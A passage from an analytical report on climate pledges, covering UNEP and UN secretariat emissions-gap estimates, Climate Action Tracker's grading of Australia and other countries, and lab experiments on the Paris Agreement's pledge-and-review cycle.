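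This assumption can affect the result more than the pledges do. Suppose the world emits 36 billion tons of CO2 in 2035. If emissions stay at that level until 2100, they add about 2,340 billion tons. If they fall by 1.5% a year, they add about 1,500 billion. At 0.45°C per 1,000 billion tons, the difference in warming is nearly 0.4°C. UNEP projects warming of 2.8°C this century on current policies and 2.6°C if governments also carry out their pledges, a difference of 0.2°C.

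Finally, analysts put the emissions path into a simple climate model. It calculates global averages instead of detailed weather, so they can run it many times with different assumptions about how strongly the climate responds. They then choose which probability to report. UNEP usually gives the temperature that warming has a 66% chance of staying below, while Climate Action Tracker gives the median, which warming has a 50% chance of exceeding.

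Forster and colleagues' carbon budgets give a rough idea of the effect. Emitting another 1,050 billion tons of CO2 would leave an even chance of staying below 2°C and a two-in-three chance of staying below about 2.1°C. Climate Action Tracker also projects 2.6°C for the 2030 and 2035 targets, but UNEP's figure would be at least a tenth of a degree lower at even odds, so the two organizations agree less closely than they seem to.

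### UNEP's 2026 estimate

UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2026* puts global emissions in 2025 at 58.4 billion tons of CO2e, give or take 5.5 billion. That is about 0.1 billion less than in 2024, but UNEP does not consider the drop a sign that emissions have peaked. According to the summary on Desdemona Despair, CO2 from fossil fuels rose again, but a fall of about 0.5 billion tons in land-use emissions, partly due to fewer wildfires, offset the increase. Over the past decade, 63 countries lowered their emissions by a total of 1.8 billion tons, while 124 others raised theirs by 7.2 billion.

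If governments fully carry out the new pledges, emissions will fall by 11–15% between 2025 and 2035. UNEP compares this with two paths. On the "lowest possible" overshoot path for 1.5°C, emissions fall by 45% and warming peaks at 1.7–1.8°C before coming back down. On the "below 2°C" path, they fall by 24%, with a 66% chance that warming peaks no higher than 1.9°C.

Multiplying these percentages by 58.4 billion tons gives a rough check on the published gaps. An 11% cut would leave emissions of 52.0 billion tons in 2035, and a 15% cut would leave 49.6 billion. The table uses 49.6 billion because UNEP's published gaps include conditional pledges.

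| Path | Cut from 2025 | Emissions in 2035 (billion tons) | Recalculated gap (billion tons) | Published gap (billion tons) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 2°C | 24% | 44.4 | 5.3 | 6 |
| Lowest 1.5°C overshoot | 45% | 32.1 | 17.5 | 16 |

Rounding can explain the difference for 2°C, because half a percentage point is about 0.3 billion tons, but it cannot explain the whole difference for 1.5°C. The percentages put the two paths about 12 billion tons apart, while the published gaps put them only 10 billion apart. Each path summarizes many model runs, and the models do not all start from exactly 58.4 billion tons in 2025. UNEP probably took the percentages and the tonnages from the runs separately, so they would not match exactly.

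The spread among those runs is a larger source of uncertainty. On the lowest-overshoot path, the cut needed by 2035 ranges from 30% to 60%, which by the same arithmetic means a gap of 9 to 26 billion tons. For the 2°C path, the range is 9% to 51%. A 15% cut would therefore be enough for the 2°C runs with the smallest 2035 cuts, but those runs require much faster cuts after 2035 or more CO2 removal. The gap in a single year shows how far the pledges fall short of a typical path, but it cannot show that the temperature limit is out of reach.

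The lowest-overshoot path requires emissions to fall by an average of 5.7% a year between 2025 and 2035, but the pledges imply a fall of 1.2–1.6% a year.

### A new benchmark for 1.5°C

In earlier reports, UNEP measured the gap against paths that kept warming to 1.5°C with "no or limited" overshoot, meaning they exceeded 1.5°C by less than 0.1°C. Measured against the 1.5°C path in its 2025 report, this year's pledges would leave a gap of 25 billion tons instead of 16 billion. The change of benchmark alone therefore reduced the gap by 9 billion tons, or more than a third.

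UNEP replaced the old path because the world can no longer follow it. The path came from scenarios in the last IPCC assessment that assumed deep emissions cuts from 2020, which did not happen. An even chance of staying below 1.5°C would now require net-zero CO2 by early 2032. The new scenarios start their cuts in 2025. They also limit near-term growth in wind, solar, nuclear, hydropower and underground CO2 storage, based on current trends and planned projects. Other limits, such as those on bioenergy use, protect food supplies and biodiversity.

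The benchmark for 2°C also moved, though this has attracted less attention. UNEP's *Emissions Gap Report 2025* (2025) said that emissions in 2035 had to be 35% below 2019 levels for 2°C and 55% below for 1.5°C. The secretariat's figures imply 2019 emissions of about 55.6 billion tons, so all four benchmarks can be roughly converted into tons.

| Benchmark | Cut by 2035 | Emissions in 2035 (billion tons) |
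|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C, 2025 report | 55% below 2019 | About 25 |
| Lowest 1.5°C overshoot, 2026 report | 45% below 2025 | About 32 |
| 2°C, 2025 report | 35% below 2019 | About 36 |
| Below 2°C, 2026 report | 24% below 2025 | About 44 |

The new 1.5°C benchmark is closer to the old 2°C benchmark than to the old 1.5°C one. The 2°C benchmark rose by about 8 billion tons, so this year's pledges leave a gap of about 6 billion tons instead of the 14 billion they would leave under the old benchmark. A later start does not make it easier to stay below 2°C, because countries will probably have to make up for most of the extra 2035 emissions afterwards, through faster cuts or more removals. The 2035 gap does not include that effort.

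The main objection is that a benchmark that starts from current emissions rewards delay. Robiou du Pont and colleagues made the same criticism of fair-share paths that restart from each country's latest emissions. If governments do nothing for another five years, UNEP will have to draw a new path with a higher peak, and the gap could shrink again. The 2026 path was already becoming outdated when UNEP published it, because it assumes that strict cuts began in 2025. If emissions in 2026 are the same as in 2025, the required cut over the remaining nine years rises from 5.7% to about 6.4% a year.

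Another worry is how governments will react. In *UNEP climate overshoot report 'risks being call to apathy, not to arms'* (2026), a response to a separate UNEP report about overshoot, Climate Analytics accepted that warming will pass 1.5°C but complained that UNEP hardly mentioned phasing out fossil fuels.

Rogelj writes that the smaller gap is "NOT a sign of progress" and describes the result as a smaller gap but a worse future. UNEP also shows the old benchmark in its main chart, and the gap to that benchmark is 25 billion tons. Showing both is the right approach, because governments planning their next targets need a path they can still follow, and judging the past decade requires a benchmark that has not moved. The risk is that officials and journalists will quote only the figure of 16 billion tons.

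### The UN secretariat's changing estimate

The secretariat does a similar sum each year but measures the cut from 2019. Its estimate has changed a good deal in a year.

| Date | New pledges counted | Change in world emissions, 2019–2035 |
|---|---|---|
| 28 October 2025 | 64 parties, 30% of emissions | About −10% |
| 10 November 2025 | 113 parties, 69% of emissions | −12% (range −18% to −7%) |
| 27 October 2026 | 154 countries, 71% of emissions | −6%, or −9% with conditional targets |

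The October 2025 estimate was largely a projection because the secretariat had to model the pledges of countries that together produced most of the world's emissions. China and the European Union were among those that filed in the next two weeks, so the November figure is much more reliable.

An Agence France-Presse story on the news site Muser Press gives two reasons why the estimated cut in emissions shrank in 2026. The secretariat removed the United States from the total, and it replaced modeled pledges with real ones as more countries filed. The second change can lower the estimated cut because one of the secretariat's assumptions was that countries without a pledge would move toward their long-term targets. When one of those countries filed a pledge weaker than that, total projected emissions for 2035 rose. India, the largest emitter to file in 2026, promised little beyond its existing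 policies.

The American exit was probably the larger cause. The United States emitted a little under 6 billion tons of CO2e in 2019, after subtracting what its forests absorbed, and its abandoned pledge would have cut that to about 2.5 billion. The difference is over 3 billion tons, or about 6% of world emissions. If the secretariat now assumes that American emissions will stay fairly close to their 2019 level, that assumption alone would shrink the worldwide cut by five or six percentage points, nearly all of the fall from 12% to 6%.

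The fall may also be smaller than it looks. The 12% is the midpoint of a range that includes both conditional and unconditional pledges. If the new 6% counts only unconditional pledges, the comparable figure for 2026 is about 7.5%, halfway between 6% and 9%.

The secretariat and UNEP project nearly the same emissions if governments keep their promises. Most of the difference between the secretariat's 6–9% cut and UNEP's 11–15% cut comes from their different base years. The secretariat's 6% cut from 55.6 billion tons leaves 52.3 billion, and UNEP's 11% cut from 58.4 billion leaves 52.0 billion. With conditional targets included, the cuts of 9% and 15% leave 50.6 billion and 49.6 billion.

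News reports based on the two estimates nevertheless sounded very different. Hürriyet Daily News reported that the pledges would deliver a tenth of the necessary cut, while Eco-Business' *Countries' climate plans point to 2.6°C* gave the share as "at most a third". The first figure is 6% divided by the 60% cut from 2019 levels that the IPCC's older 1.5°C paths require. The second is 15% divided by UNEP's new 45%. The higher figure counts conditional pledges, starts from a year with higher emissions and uses the easier benchmark.

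### How much the American exit changed the warming projections

UNEP's projection for the pledges had improved in 2025 and worsened again in 2026.

| What governments carry out | 2024 report | 2025 report | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current policies | 3.1°C | 2.8°C | 2.8°C |
| Pledges for 2030 and 2035 | 2.6–2.8°C | 2.3–2.5°C | 2.6°C |
| Pledges and all net-zero targets | 1.9°C | 1.9°C | 2.1°C |

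The 2025 improvement in projected warming was much smaller than it appeared. UNEP (2025) attributed a third of the 0.3°C drop to changes in its method and expected the American withdrawal from the Paris Agreement to cancel another 0.1°C. That left about 0.1°C from new pledges and policies in all other countries.

Experts differ on how much of the rise in 2026 is due to the United States. Rogelj mainly blames US policy rollbacks, while IIASA mentions changes in participation in the Agreement and revised estimates of past emissions. *UN projections say world is losing ground* (2026), an Associated Press story in Arab News, blames the country "a bit" in its headline but "largely" in the summary beneath it.

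A rough calculation supports the lower estimates. If American emissions stayed 3 billion tons a year above the abandoned path from 2035 to 2100, the extra would total 195 billion tons, or about 0.09°C of warming if all of it were CO2. Climate Action Tracker's estimate is similar, at 0.06–0.07°C, but it is not independent of UNEP's because UNEP uses the tracker's data. The exit can therefore explain up to about half of the 0.2°C rise in the projection that includes net-zero targets. Revisions to past emissions probably explain some of the rest. UNEP had put 2024 emissions at 57.7 billion tons, according to Carbon Brief, but UNEP's 2026 report implies about 58.5 billion.

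When the outlook appears to worsen depends partly on when each group counted the withdrawal. Climate Action Tracker included it in its 2025 projections, while UNEP and the secretariat kept the pledge in their totals until 2026, after the withdrawal had taken legal effect. Anyone comparing only the UN's totals would conclude that the outlook worsened in 2026, although much of the damage dated from 2025.

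Governments nearly adopted UNEP's latest figure as evidence of success. The draft of the failed Antalya pact, which the UNFCCC published, said that expected warming had been more than 4°C "according to some projections" before the Paris Agreement and had fallen to around 2.6°C with full implementation of national plans. But UNEP's projections based on pledges were 3–3.5°C ten years ago. On that measure, the improvement is 0.4–0.9°C, not 1.4°C or more, and it depends on governments keeping pledges that many are not on course to keep.

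## How independent trackers rate single countries

Governments barred the treaty's bodies from judging whether an individual country's pledge is ambitious enough, because they wanted to stay free to set their own targets. Research institutes and campaign groups grade the pledges instead, under their own rules and without a mandate from the treaty.

### Who does the grading

The best-known grades come from Climate Action Tracker, a project run by two non-profit institutes, Climate Analytics and NewClimate Institute. Foundations and governments fund it. Germany alone has granted it about €14 million for 2016 to 2029, according to the International Climate Initiative's *Climate Action Tracker*. The project assesses 41 countries. It lacks the resources to assess every pledge, according to its own *Global emissions and temperature*, so most parties have no grade.

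The Climate Change Performance Index (CCPI) ranks 63 countries and the European Union each year. The campaign group Germanwatch publishes it with NewClimate Institute and Climate Action Network, an alliance of environmental groups. *CCPI Results 2026* (Burck, Uhlich and colleagues, 2025) scored countries on emissions, renewable energy, energy use and climate policy.

Climate Equity Reference is a calculator from EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute, the groups behind Greenhouse Development Rights. Its core funders are the Stockholm institute, the Rockefeller Brothers Fund and the charity Christian Aid, according to Greenhouse Development Rights' *About the Climate Equity Reference Project*. Users choose how to weigh past emissions against wealth, and the calculator works out each country's share. The Stockholm Environment Institute's *Climate Equity Reference Calculator* stresses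 that there is no single "correct" result.

Paris Equity Check, a website based on research by Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues, also compares pledges with equity rules. Net Zero Tracker examines only net-zero targets. NewClimate Institute is a partner in three of these trackers, including Net Zero Tracker, so agreement among those three is weaker evidence than it seems.

### Australia's grade, step by step

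Climate Action Tracker has five grades: "1.5°C Paris Agreement compatible", "Almost sufficient", "Insufficient", "Highly insufficient" and "Critically insufficient". For most components, a grade corresponds to the warming that would follow if every country made a similar effort, so "Insufficient" means 2–3°C. Climate Action Tracker's *Australia*, updated for COP31, rates the country "Insufficient" overall.

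The grade depends mainly on four numbers for 2030, which Climate Action Tracker's *2035 NDC* lists. They exclude forests and other land use, because a drought or fire can quickly reverse forests' absorption of carbon.

| Australia in 2030 | Cut from 2005 |
|---|---|
| Current policies | 23% |
| NDC target | 25% |
| Domestic pathway for 1.5°C | 43% |
| Fair share for 1.5°C | 55% |

The tracker first rates a country's adopted policies. It estimates the country's emissions if those policies take effect, then compares them with either the domestic pathway or the fair share, whichever gives the better grade. Australia is 20 percentage points short of its domestic pathway, so the tracker rates its policies "Insufficient".

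The domestic pathway comes from global models that place emission cuts wherever they are cheapest. These models cover large regions, so the tracker divides each region's emissions among its countries. In Climate Action Tracker's *CAT rating methodology* (2021), countries' emissions per unit of GDP converge on the regional level by 2100, but each country keeps its 2015 share of the region's farm emissions, which is a form of grandfathering. The tracker considers the result a minimum for rich countries, because the models underestimate how early those countries could reach net zero.

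Next it compares the target with the same pathway. Australia has promised 25% against a required 43%, another "Insufficient".

The third comparison is with a fair-share range, which the tracker builds from more than 40 studies of how to divide the global effort and its own calculations. It sorts the results into seven categories, such as historical responsibility and equal emissions per person, and gives each category equal weight. It drops the most extreme 5% at each end, then calculates how much the world would warm if every country emitted at the same relative position in its own range.

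For example, the studies might give one country a range of 20–100 million tons and another 200–400 million. If warming stays within 1.5°C when every country is a quarter of the way up its range, these two countries' limits are 40 million and 250 million tons. This method requires Australia to cut emissions by 55%. Australia could make 43 percentage points of that cut at home and pay for the other 12 abroad. Its 25% target is again rated "Insufficient".

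The rating for climate finance, the fourth component, depends mostly on how much a government has given since 2015 compared with its fair share. The tracker also considers whether the amount is rising, what the government has promised for the future, and whether it funds fossil fuel projects abroad. Australia gets "Critically insufficient", the lowest grade. Climate Action Tracker acknowledges in *Finance* that the data are inconsistent and that no one has assessed how much the money reduces emissions.

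To calculate a country's overall grade, the tracker takes the better of its fair-share and finance grades and averages it with the grade for how its target compares with the domestic pathway. It then averages the result with the policy grade. If a country falls between two grades, it gets the lower one. The table numbers the grades from 1 (critically insufficient) to 5 (1.5°C compatible) to show the arithmetic.

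| | Policies | Target, domestic pathway | Target, fair share | Finance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia, May 2022 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Australia, latest | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| United Kingdom, 2021 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| United Kingdom, latest | 3 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Norway, latest | 4 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 4 |

In Climate Action Tracker's *Australia* (2022), the component grades averaged 2.75, which rounded down to "Highly insufficient". A month later the government raised its 2030 target from 26–28% to 43%, counting land use. The new target improved one component by one grade, which was enough to lift the overall grade.

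Australia's finance grade has no effect on its overall rating, because only the better of the two grades counts. Under the published rule, the government could stop all climate finance and still be rated "Insufficient". The rule is meant to reward countries that pay for emissions cuts abroad, but it doesn't penalize countries for failing to do so.

The overall grade also covers only 2030. The tracker assesses Australia's 2035 pledge separately. Excluding land use, the pledge is a cut of 47–56%, which is close to the 58% on the domestic pathway but below the 74% fair share. Current policies would deliver a 29% cut, about half of what the domestic pathway requires.

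### Several verdicts on one pledge

Australia has pledged to cut emissions to 62–70% below 2005 levels by 2035, with land use included. Other groups have compared the pledge with their own benchmarks. CGS, a research center at the University of Maryland, uses its "high ambition" pathways. Climate Action Network's *NDC 3.0 Analysis briefs* (2025) use a fair-share benchmark, and the Climate Council, an Australian non-profit, divides the carbon budget equally per person.

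| Benchmark | Cut required by 2035 | Does 62–70% meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| CGS | 69–73% | Only at the top of the range |
| Climate Action Tracker, domestic pathway | At least 76% | No |
| Climate Council | 100% | No |
| Climate Action Network | 120–156% | No |

CGS and Climate Action Tracker both assess what Australia could do at home, so they disagree because they chose different pathways. Climate Action Network wants a domestic cut of at least 75%, almost the same as the tracker's figure. The two differ on how much Australia owes beyond its borders, since a cut of more than 100% means paying for reductions elsewhere or removing more CO2 than the country emits.

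Land use explains part of that difference. The tracker's fair share of 74% would be roughly 85–90% if it counted the land sink, depending on its size. The remaining gap of at least 30 points must come mostly from the equity rule. The Climate Council's result allows 1.9°C of warming but is also stricter than the tracker's fair share, because Australians emit so much per person that they use up an equal share quickly.

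When Australia's land-use figures change, the same climate target can allow a different amount of emissions from the rest of the economy. By 2024 the country's net emissions were 28% below 2005, but without land use they had fallen by only 2%. The government's forecast of how much CO2 the land would absorb in 2030 quadrupled between 2021 and 2024, then fell in 2025. Climate Action Tracker's *Australia* (2024) estimated that the 2030 target, a 43% cut from 2005 levels, allowed 422 million tons from the rest of the economy. Climate Action Tracker now estimates 398 million, although the target is still 43%.

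The trackers disagree in a different way about the United Kingdom. Climate Action Tracker's *United Kingdom* rates the country "Insufficient", while the Climate Change Performance Index's *United Kingdom* ranks it seventh, among the "high performers". Both can be right, because a country can do better than most others and still fall far short of what the 1.5°C goal requires. The index partly accounts for this by leaving its top three places empty when no country does well enough.

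Poor countries get their best ratings when equity is the only test. *Fair Share Pathways to Combat Global Climate Breakdown*, from the CVF-V20 group of climate-vulnerable countries, applied one equity framework to every pledge and found that most parties were doing their fair share. Climate Action Tracker applies other tests as well. In its 2021 example, Ethiopia passed both fair-share tests but was rated only "Almost sufficient" overall because its conditional target, which it wanted foreign support to meet, was too weak.

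### How far to trust a grade

Climate Action Tracker publishes its method in far more detail than most governments use to defend their pledges, but there are gaps. It began using new domestic pathways in September 2023, but its *Modelled domestic pathways* still says they will be described "shortly". Climate Equity Reference is more open, because Holz, Kemp-Benedict and colleagues (2019) released its code in *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator*. However, its developers often change the underlying data and ask users to check with them before publishing results.

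An adjustable calculator can also give a single answer when someone else chooses the settings. Greenhouse Development Rights' *Climatefairshares.org* (2014) describes a map that campaigners built on one "high equity" profile, which counted emissions since 1850, so viewers saw one answer per country.

Climate Action Tracker avoids choosing one equity rule, but its averaging also involves value choices. It gives seven categories equal weight, which isn't neutral because ability to pay features in at least three of them. The method also adjusts older studies to recent emissions. Climate Citizen's *Australian climate action rated Highly Insufficient by Climate Action Tracker* (2021) quotes the tracker's acknowledgment that this adjustment made Australia's fair share more lenient because its emissions had risen, and Germany's stricter because its emissions had fallen. Robiou du Pont and colleagues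 criticize this reward for delay.

Trackers also choose whether to count emissions from exported fuels. Burning Australia's exported coal and gas produced more than twice as much as its domestic emissions in 2022, but the comparisons with the pathway and fair share count only a country's domestic emissions. This is partly why Climate Action Tracker's *Norway* rates the country, a large oil and gas exporter, "Almost sufficient".

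Grades from different years are hard to compare. Before September 2021, Climate Action Tracker rated only targets, and only against fair shares. Britain's 2030 target has not changed, but its grade fell from the top one in the tracker's *United Kingdom* (2021) to "Almost sufficient" today, probably because of the new pathways. The fall in Britain's policy grade is better evidence of a real problem, since the tracker points to stalled progress before the 2024 change of government.

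Egypt's objection at Antalya, that nobody has defined a 1.5°C-aligned NDC, also applies to trackers. Climate Action Tracker accepts that no agreed guidelines exist for a fair contribution, so it draws on many published views instead of one. This is reasonable, but someone still has to decide which studies to include and how to weigh them. Australia could object that the Agreement lets it count forests. The tracker's reply, that sinks are volatile and can hide a lack of progress elsewhere, is convincing in Australia's case.

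The graders are also advocates. Climate Analytics (2025) called for a stronger Australian target in the same month that the government announced one. A government that dislikes its grade can therefore easily call the grader partisan, although advocacy doesn't make the grades wrong and anyone can check the four numbers behind them.

### From "Paris-compatible" to "Paris-aligned"

Climate Action Tracker's older "Paris-compatible" pathways allowed warming to overshoot 1.5°C slightly, peaking below 1.6°C and returning below 1.5°C by 2100. In the "Paris-aligned" pathways that replaced them at the global level in November 2026, overshoot lasts about a decade longer and total exposure to warming above 1.5°C is roughly three times as large, according to Climate Action Tracker's *Emissions Pathways*.

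To qualify, a scenario must reach net zero for all greenhouse gases by 2100 and have a better than 66% chance of being below 1.5°C in that year. Five scenarios passed, and some of the others missed the temperature test by as little as 0.02°C, which makes the boundary somewhat arbitrary. The main scenario comes from Climate Analytics and the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, so one of the tracker's partners helped write the standard.

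Australia's latest rating still uses the "compatible" pathways. The new pathways have higher emissions in 2030 and steeper cuts afterwards. If the tracker applies them to single countries, some governments could get a better grade for 2030 without doing anything, and would then face harder benchmarks for later years.

### Courts, newspapers, investors and governments

Lawyers are interested in the ratings because courts lack a formula for national shares. Ritz (2022), in *Towards a Methodology for Specifying States' Mitigation Obligations*, argues that the tracker's fair-share tool is the best available way to specify states' obligations. A judge who adopted the tool would also adopt its weights. In 2026, the Hague court used a much simpler rule as its reference point, equal shares per person.

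Publishers time their ratings for the yearly climate conference, when journalists want stories about their own countries. During the Antalya conference, the German regional paper MOZ reported in *Weltklimakonferenz in Antalya* (2026) that Germany had slipped to the middle of a new ranking and that experts had criticized its plans for natural gas. The TPI Centre's *State of the Sovereign Transition 2026* (2026), a separate assessment for investors who buy government bonds, covers 85 countries and now includes a benchmark for staying below 2°C.

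There is less evidence that grades change what governments do. Australia's rating improved in 2022 because voters had elected a new government that campaigned on the 43% target. In 2025 ministers adopted the 62–70% target that their official adviser, the Climate Change Authority, recommended. The authority had earlier suggested 65–75%, according to Global Government Forum's *Australia to reduce emissions by at least 62%, in latest NDC* (2025), so the final range was further from the tracker's benchmark of 76%. The government also did not change its 2030 target, despite years of "Insufficient" grades.

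## The five-year review cycle and whether it raises effort

Trackers can criticize a weak pledge, but only the government that wrote it can strengthen it. The Paris Agreement tries to get governments to strengthen their pledges through a five-year cycle in which they report on their emissions, review their collective progress and then write new pledges. The cycle has run once in full, from the 2023 stocktake to the pledges for 2035.

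### How the cycle runs

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2023 | First stocktake ends |
| End of 2024 | First biennial reports due |
| 2025 | Pledges for 2035 due |
| End of 2026 | Second biennial reports due |
| 2028 | Second stocktake ends |
| 2030 | Next pledges due, normally for 2040 |
| End of 2032 | Reports due that show whether countries met their 2030 targets |

Under Article 13, each party submits a biennial transparency report with an inventory of its greenhouse gases and the figures needed to compare its emissions with its NDC. Developed countries must also report the finance they have provided. The poorest countries and small island states may report when they are able, and other developing countries can claim some flexibility, for example by using slightly older data.

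A team of experts then checks whether the report is complete and follows the rules, and lists needed improvements. Afterwards the government answers questions from other governments in what the treaty calls a "facilitative, multilateral consideration of progress". Neither the experts nor the other governments may judge whether the pledge is ambitious enough.

This process is slow because inventories usually appear about two years after the year they cover. Official figures for 2030 will not arrive until the end of 2032, so governments will write their next pledges before anyone can formally confirm that they met the last ones.

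The 12-member compliance committee deals mainly with missing paperwork. It can open a case on its own initiative if a party fails to submit an NDC or a required report, or skips the session with other governments. It needs a party's consent to take up serious and persistent flaws in that party's reports. It can then talk to the government, help it find money or expertise, recommend an action plan or publish a finding that a document is missing. It cannot fine a country, impose a stricter target or act when a country misses its target.

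### The first stocktake and the second

The stocktake has a technical phase and a political one. In the first stocktake, experts and government delegates held three rounds of technical talks between June 2022 and June 2023, and the two officials who led the talks wrote 17 findings. The officials credited the Agreement with near-universal climate action but found that emissions were not on a path consistent with the temperature goal.

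Governments then negotiated the political conclusions in Dubai in December 2023. They recognized that limiting warming to 1.5°C would require cutting emissions to 43% below 2019 levels by 2030 and 60% below by 2035. They also called on countries to contribute to tripling the world's renewable power capacity by 2030, doubling the pace of energy efficiency improvements, and moving away from fossil fuels in energy systems. Those are strong conclusions for nearly 200 governments that each have a veto. But each country could decide how to contribute, so no country had to accept a share of the 60% cut.

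Under the schedule governments set in Dubai, the second stocktake starts in November 2026 with the collection of information, continues with technical talks in 2027 and 2028, and ends in November 2028. It will be the first to draw on the biennial reports. It may not have a new IPCC assessment to work from, because the IPCC's member governments failed throughout 2025 to agree on a timetable.

### Why a government might ignore the review

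A government that ignores the stocktake still benefits from everyone else's cuts, which economists call free riding. *An Experimental Investigation into 'Pledge and Review' in Climate Negotiations* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2016) studies this problem with a game. Each of five players holds 20 chips, five worth 10 cents and 15 worth €1, and can keep them or contribute them to the group. For every chip contributed, all five players receive 5 cents each, which represents the benefit of slowing gradual climate change.

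The game also includes a catastrophe that costs each player €20. The catastrophe is certain if the group contributes 50 chips or fewer. Each further chip lowers the risk by two percentage points, until the risk reaches zero at 100 chips. Each player has another €19 that they cannot contribute but can lose.

The table shows what one player can expect to take home.

| | Other four contribute everything | Other four contribute nothing |
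|---|---|---|
| Player contributes everything | €24.00 | €0 |
| Player contributes nothing | €30.50 | €14.50 |

Whatever the others do, the player earns more by contributing nothing than by contributing everything. But if all five reason this way, each ends up with €14.50 instead of €24.

The expensive chips are the main problem. Once the group has contributed more than 50 chips, another €1 chip is worth €2.25 to the group, but the player who gives it up gets only 45 cents of that.

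### How review might help

Reviewing each other's choices doesn't alter any of these payoffs, so in theory it should not affect what governments choose. For this reason, Barrett (2015) called review "cheap talk" in a lecture shortly before the Paris conference. The case for review therefore depends on governments caring about more than the payoffs in the table, or on those payoffs changing.

Reciprocity is one way the review cycle might raise effort. Many people contribute to a common cause if they expect others to do the same, and review shows who has. *Exploring Models for an International Legal Agreement on the Global Antimicrobial Commons*, which looks to climate treaties for lessons on drug-resistant infections, describes the Paris mechanism as "soft reciprocity". Some states act first and trust others to follow, and those that don't follow lose some of their reputation. A government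 may care about that loss because it needs partners in other negotiations, such as trade.

Cheaper technology does change the payoffs. If the price of a €1 chip fell below 45 cents, a player would gain by contributing it once the group had passed 50. The players would still have to coordinate, because each would gain only if enough others contributed too, but public pledges are well suited to that. Brookings' *Success of the Paris Agreement hinges on the credibility* compares the process to a rolling snowball: credible pledges attract investors, their money makes the technology better and cheaper, and further pledges become easier.

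Voters and campaigners can also hold a government to its published target, and some benefits of cutting emissions stay within the country. According to UC San Diego's *Will Paris Succeed?*, climate experts in most poorer countries name cleaner air and economic growth as major reasons for their governments' pledges. For those countries, the temptation to free-ride is weaker than in the game.

### The case for penalties and clubs

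Barrett and Dannenberg think it would be imprudent to rely on review alone to change the behavior of free riders. A penalty would change the payoffs directly. When the other four players contribute everything, a fine of just over 55 cents for each €1 chip withheld would remove the gain from keeping it. But a country can leave a treaty that penalizes it, as Canada did with the Kyoto Protocol.

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a way around this in 2015. Countries would form a "climate club" whose members agree on a minimum carbon price and charge a tariff on all imports from countries outside the club, which gives those countries a reason to join. In Nordhaus's model, small tariffs are enough to produce a large and stable club, while voluntary agreements without them achieve little.

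Barrett prefers separate agreements on single gases, sectors or technologies, where joining becomes more attractive as more countries join. In 2016 he and Dannenberg pointed to the Montreal Protocol talks on HFCs, potent greenhouse gases used in refrigerators and air conditioners. Governments agreed on a binding phase-down later that year.

The theory behind clubs is stronger than the theory behind review, but a club could damage the broad participation that is the Paris Agreement's clearest success. China and India already object to the European Union's carbon border charge, which covers only a few products. UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act* describes a survey in which climate experts from rich countries with strong institutions, especially in Europe, were the most likely to see trade measures as legitimate and useful. Experts elsewhere saw them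 as more of a risk to cooperation. If countries outside a club retaliated with their own tariffs, the club's members would bear economic costs too.

### Laboratory tests of pledge and review

Barrett and Dannenberg ran their game with 195 students in Magdeburg, Germany, in 39 groups. Each group chose a collective target. The players then announced individual pledges and contributed in two stages, but nothing bound them to the target or the pledges. In three of the four versions, the players also graded each other on the German school scale, from 1 for very good to 6 for insufficient. The grading took place after the pledges, between the two stages, or at the end, depending on the version.

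In every version of the experiment, average pledges fell short of the target, and average contributions fell short of the pledges. Review tended to raise targets and pledges, but had no clear effect on contributions. The version with grading at the end came closest to showing one. Groups in that version contributed about 69 chips on average, compared with 58 without review, which lowered the risk of catastrophe from 84% to 62%. If review had no effect, a difference this large would turn up by chance about one time in nine.

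Contributions varied much more between groups than between versions of the game. Eleven groups contributed at least 75 chips, and only one of them included a player who had given five chips or fewer in the first stage. The six groups that contributed 50 or fewer had an average of 1.66 such players. Reciprocity can reduce cooperation as well as increase it. One or two free riders could greatly reduce a group's total because the other players responded by giving less in the second stage.

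The final grades also gave players who cared about them a reason to promise little. Among players who contributed the same amount, those who had promised more got worse grades.

Most players did promise little in a later experiment, reported in *Decentralized voluntary agreements do not reduce emissions in a climate change experiment* (2025). Del Ponte, Masiliūnas and Lim recruited 371 people from a university subject pool in Singapore. In groups of three, they chose how much to produce in each of 18 rounds, and higher total production raised the risk of a disaster that would wipe out a player's earnings for the round. Purely selfish players would produce 25.8 units each, which would make the risk 60%. The best level for the group was 19.2 units each, with a risk of 33%.

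After three rounds, most groups got new rules. In some versions, players wrote their own pledges, voted on whether to accept them as a set, and then decided individually whether to join. Some versions fined members who exceeded their pledges. Others let players rate one another, and the organizers had a tree planted in the top-rated player's name.

| Version | Average production | Joined | Kept their pledge | Pledged less than they first produced |
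|---|---|---|---|---|
| No agreement | 23.5 | – | – | – |
| Pledges | 23.6 | 85% | 90% | 33% |
| Pledges and ratings | 23.5 | 89% | 94% | 16% |
| Pledges and fines | 24.0 | 80% | 98% | 19% |
| Pledges, fines and ratings | 23.6 | 67% | 96% | 13% |

None of the rules reduced production. Most players joined and kept their pledges, but few had pledged to do anything new. Fines improved compliance, which was already high. Adding ratings seems to have made pledges less ambitious, though the statistical evidence is weak. Similarly, India is likely to meet its 2035 targets without new policies.

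The experiment also gives reason to be cautious about penalties, but it doesn't refute Nordhaus. Del Ponte and colleagues fined only players who had joined the agreement and broken a promise, so anyone could avoid the fine by staying out or promising little. In Nordhaus's climate club, countries that stay out face a tariff, and all members have to meet the same standard.

The rule that each pledge must go beyond the last may add to the caution. In *The Ratchet Effect in Social Dilemmas*, Gallier and Sturm (2021) required players to contribute at least as much as in the previous round, or strictly more. Players started low because a generous first contribution would have committed them to generous ones later. Their contributions then rose, but not by enough to make up for the low start. According to a summary by ZEW, a German research institute, the ratchet again had no positive effect in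 later experiments by Gallier, Sturm and the economist Axel Ockenfels. Having players decide on their contributions more often did help, which is an argument for a cycle shorter than five years.

Other laboratory results are more encouraging. *The Paris Agreement at Ten Years*, from the OECD, an organization of mostly rich economies, reviews an experiment in which a ratchet worked better when a binding minimum applied to the whole group. In another experiment, pledge-and-review bargaining improved results because it let willing players find out without risk whether their partners would cooperate.

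Students playing for a few euros have no voters or industries to answer to, and a group of three or five is much easier to manage than nearly 200 parties. These experiments therefore cannot predict what governments will do, but they show that high compliance is poor evidence of effort when players choose their own targets.

### Shaming and public opinion

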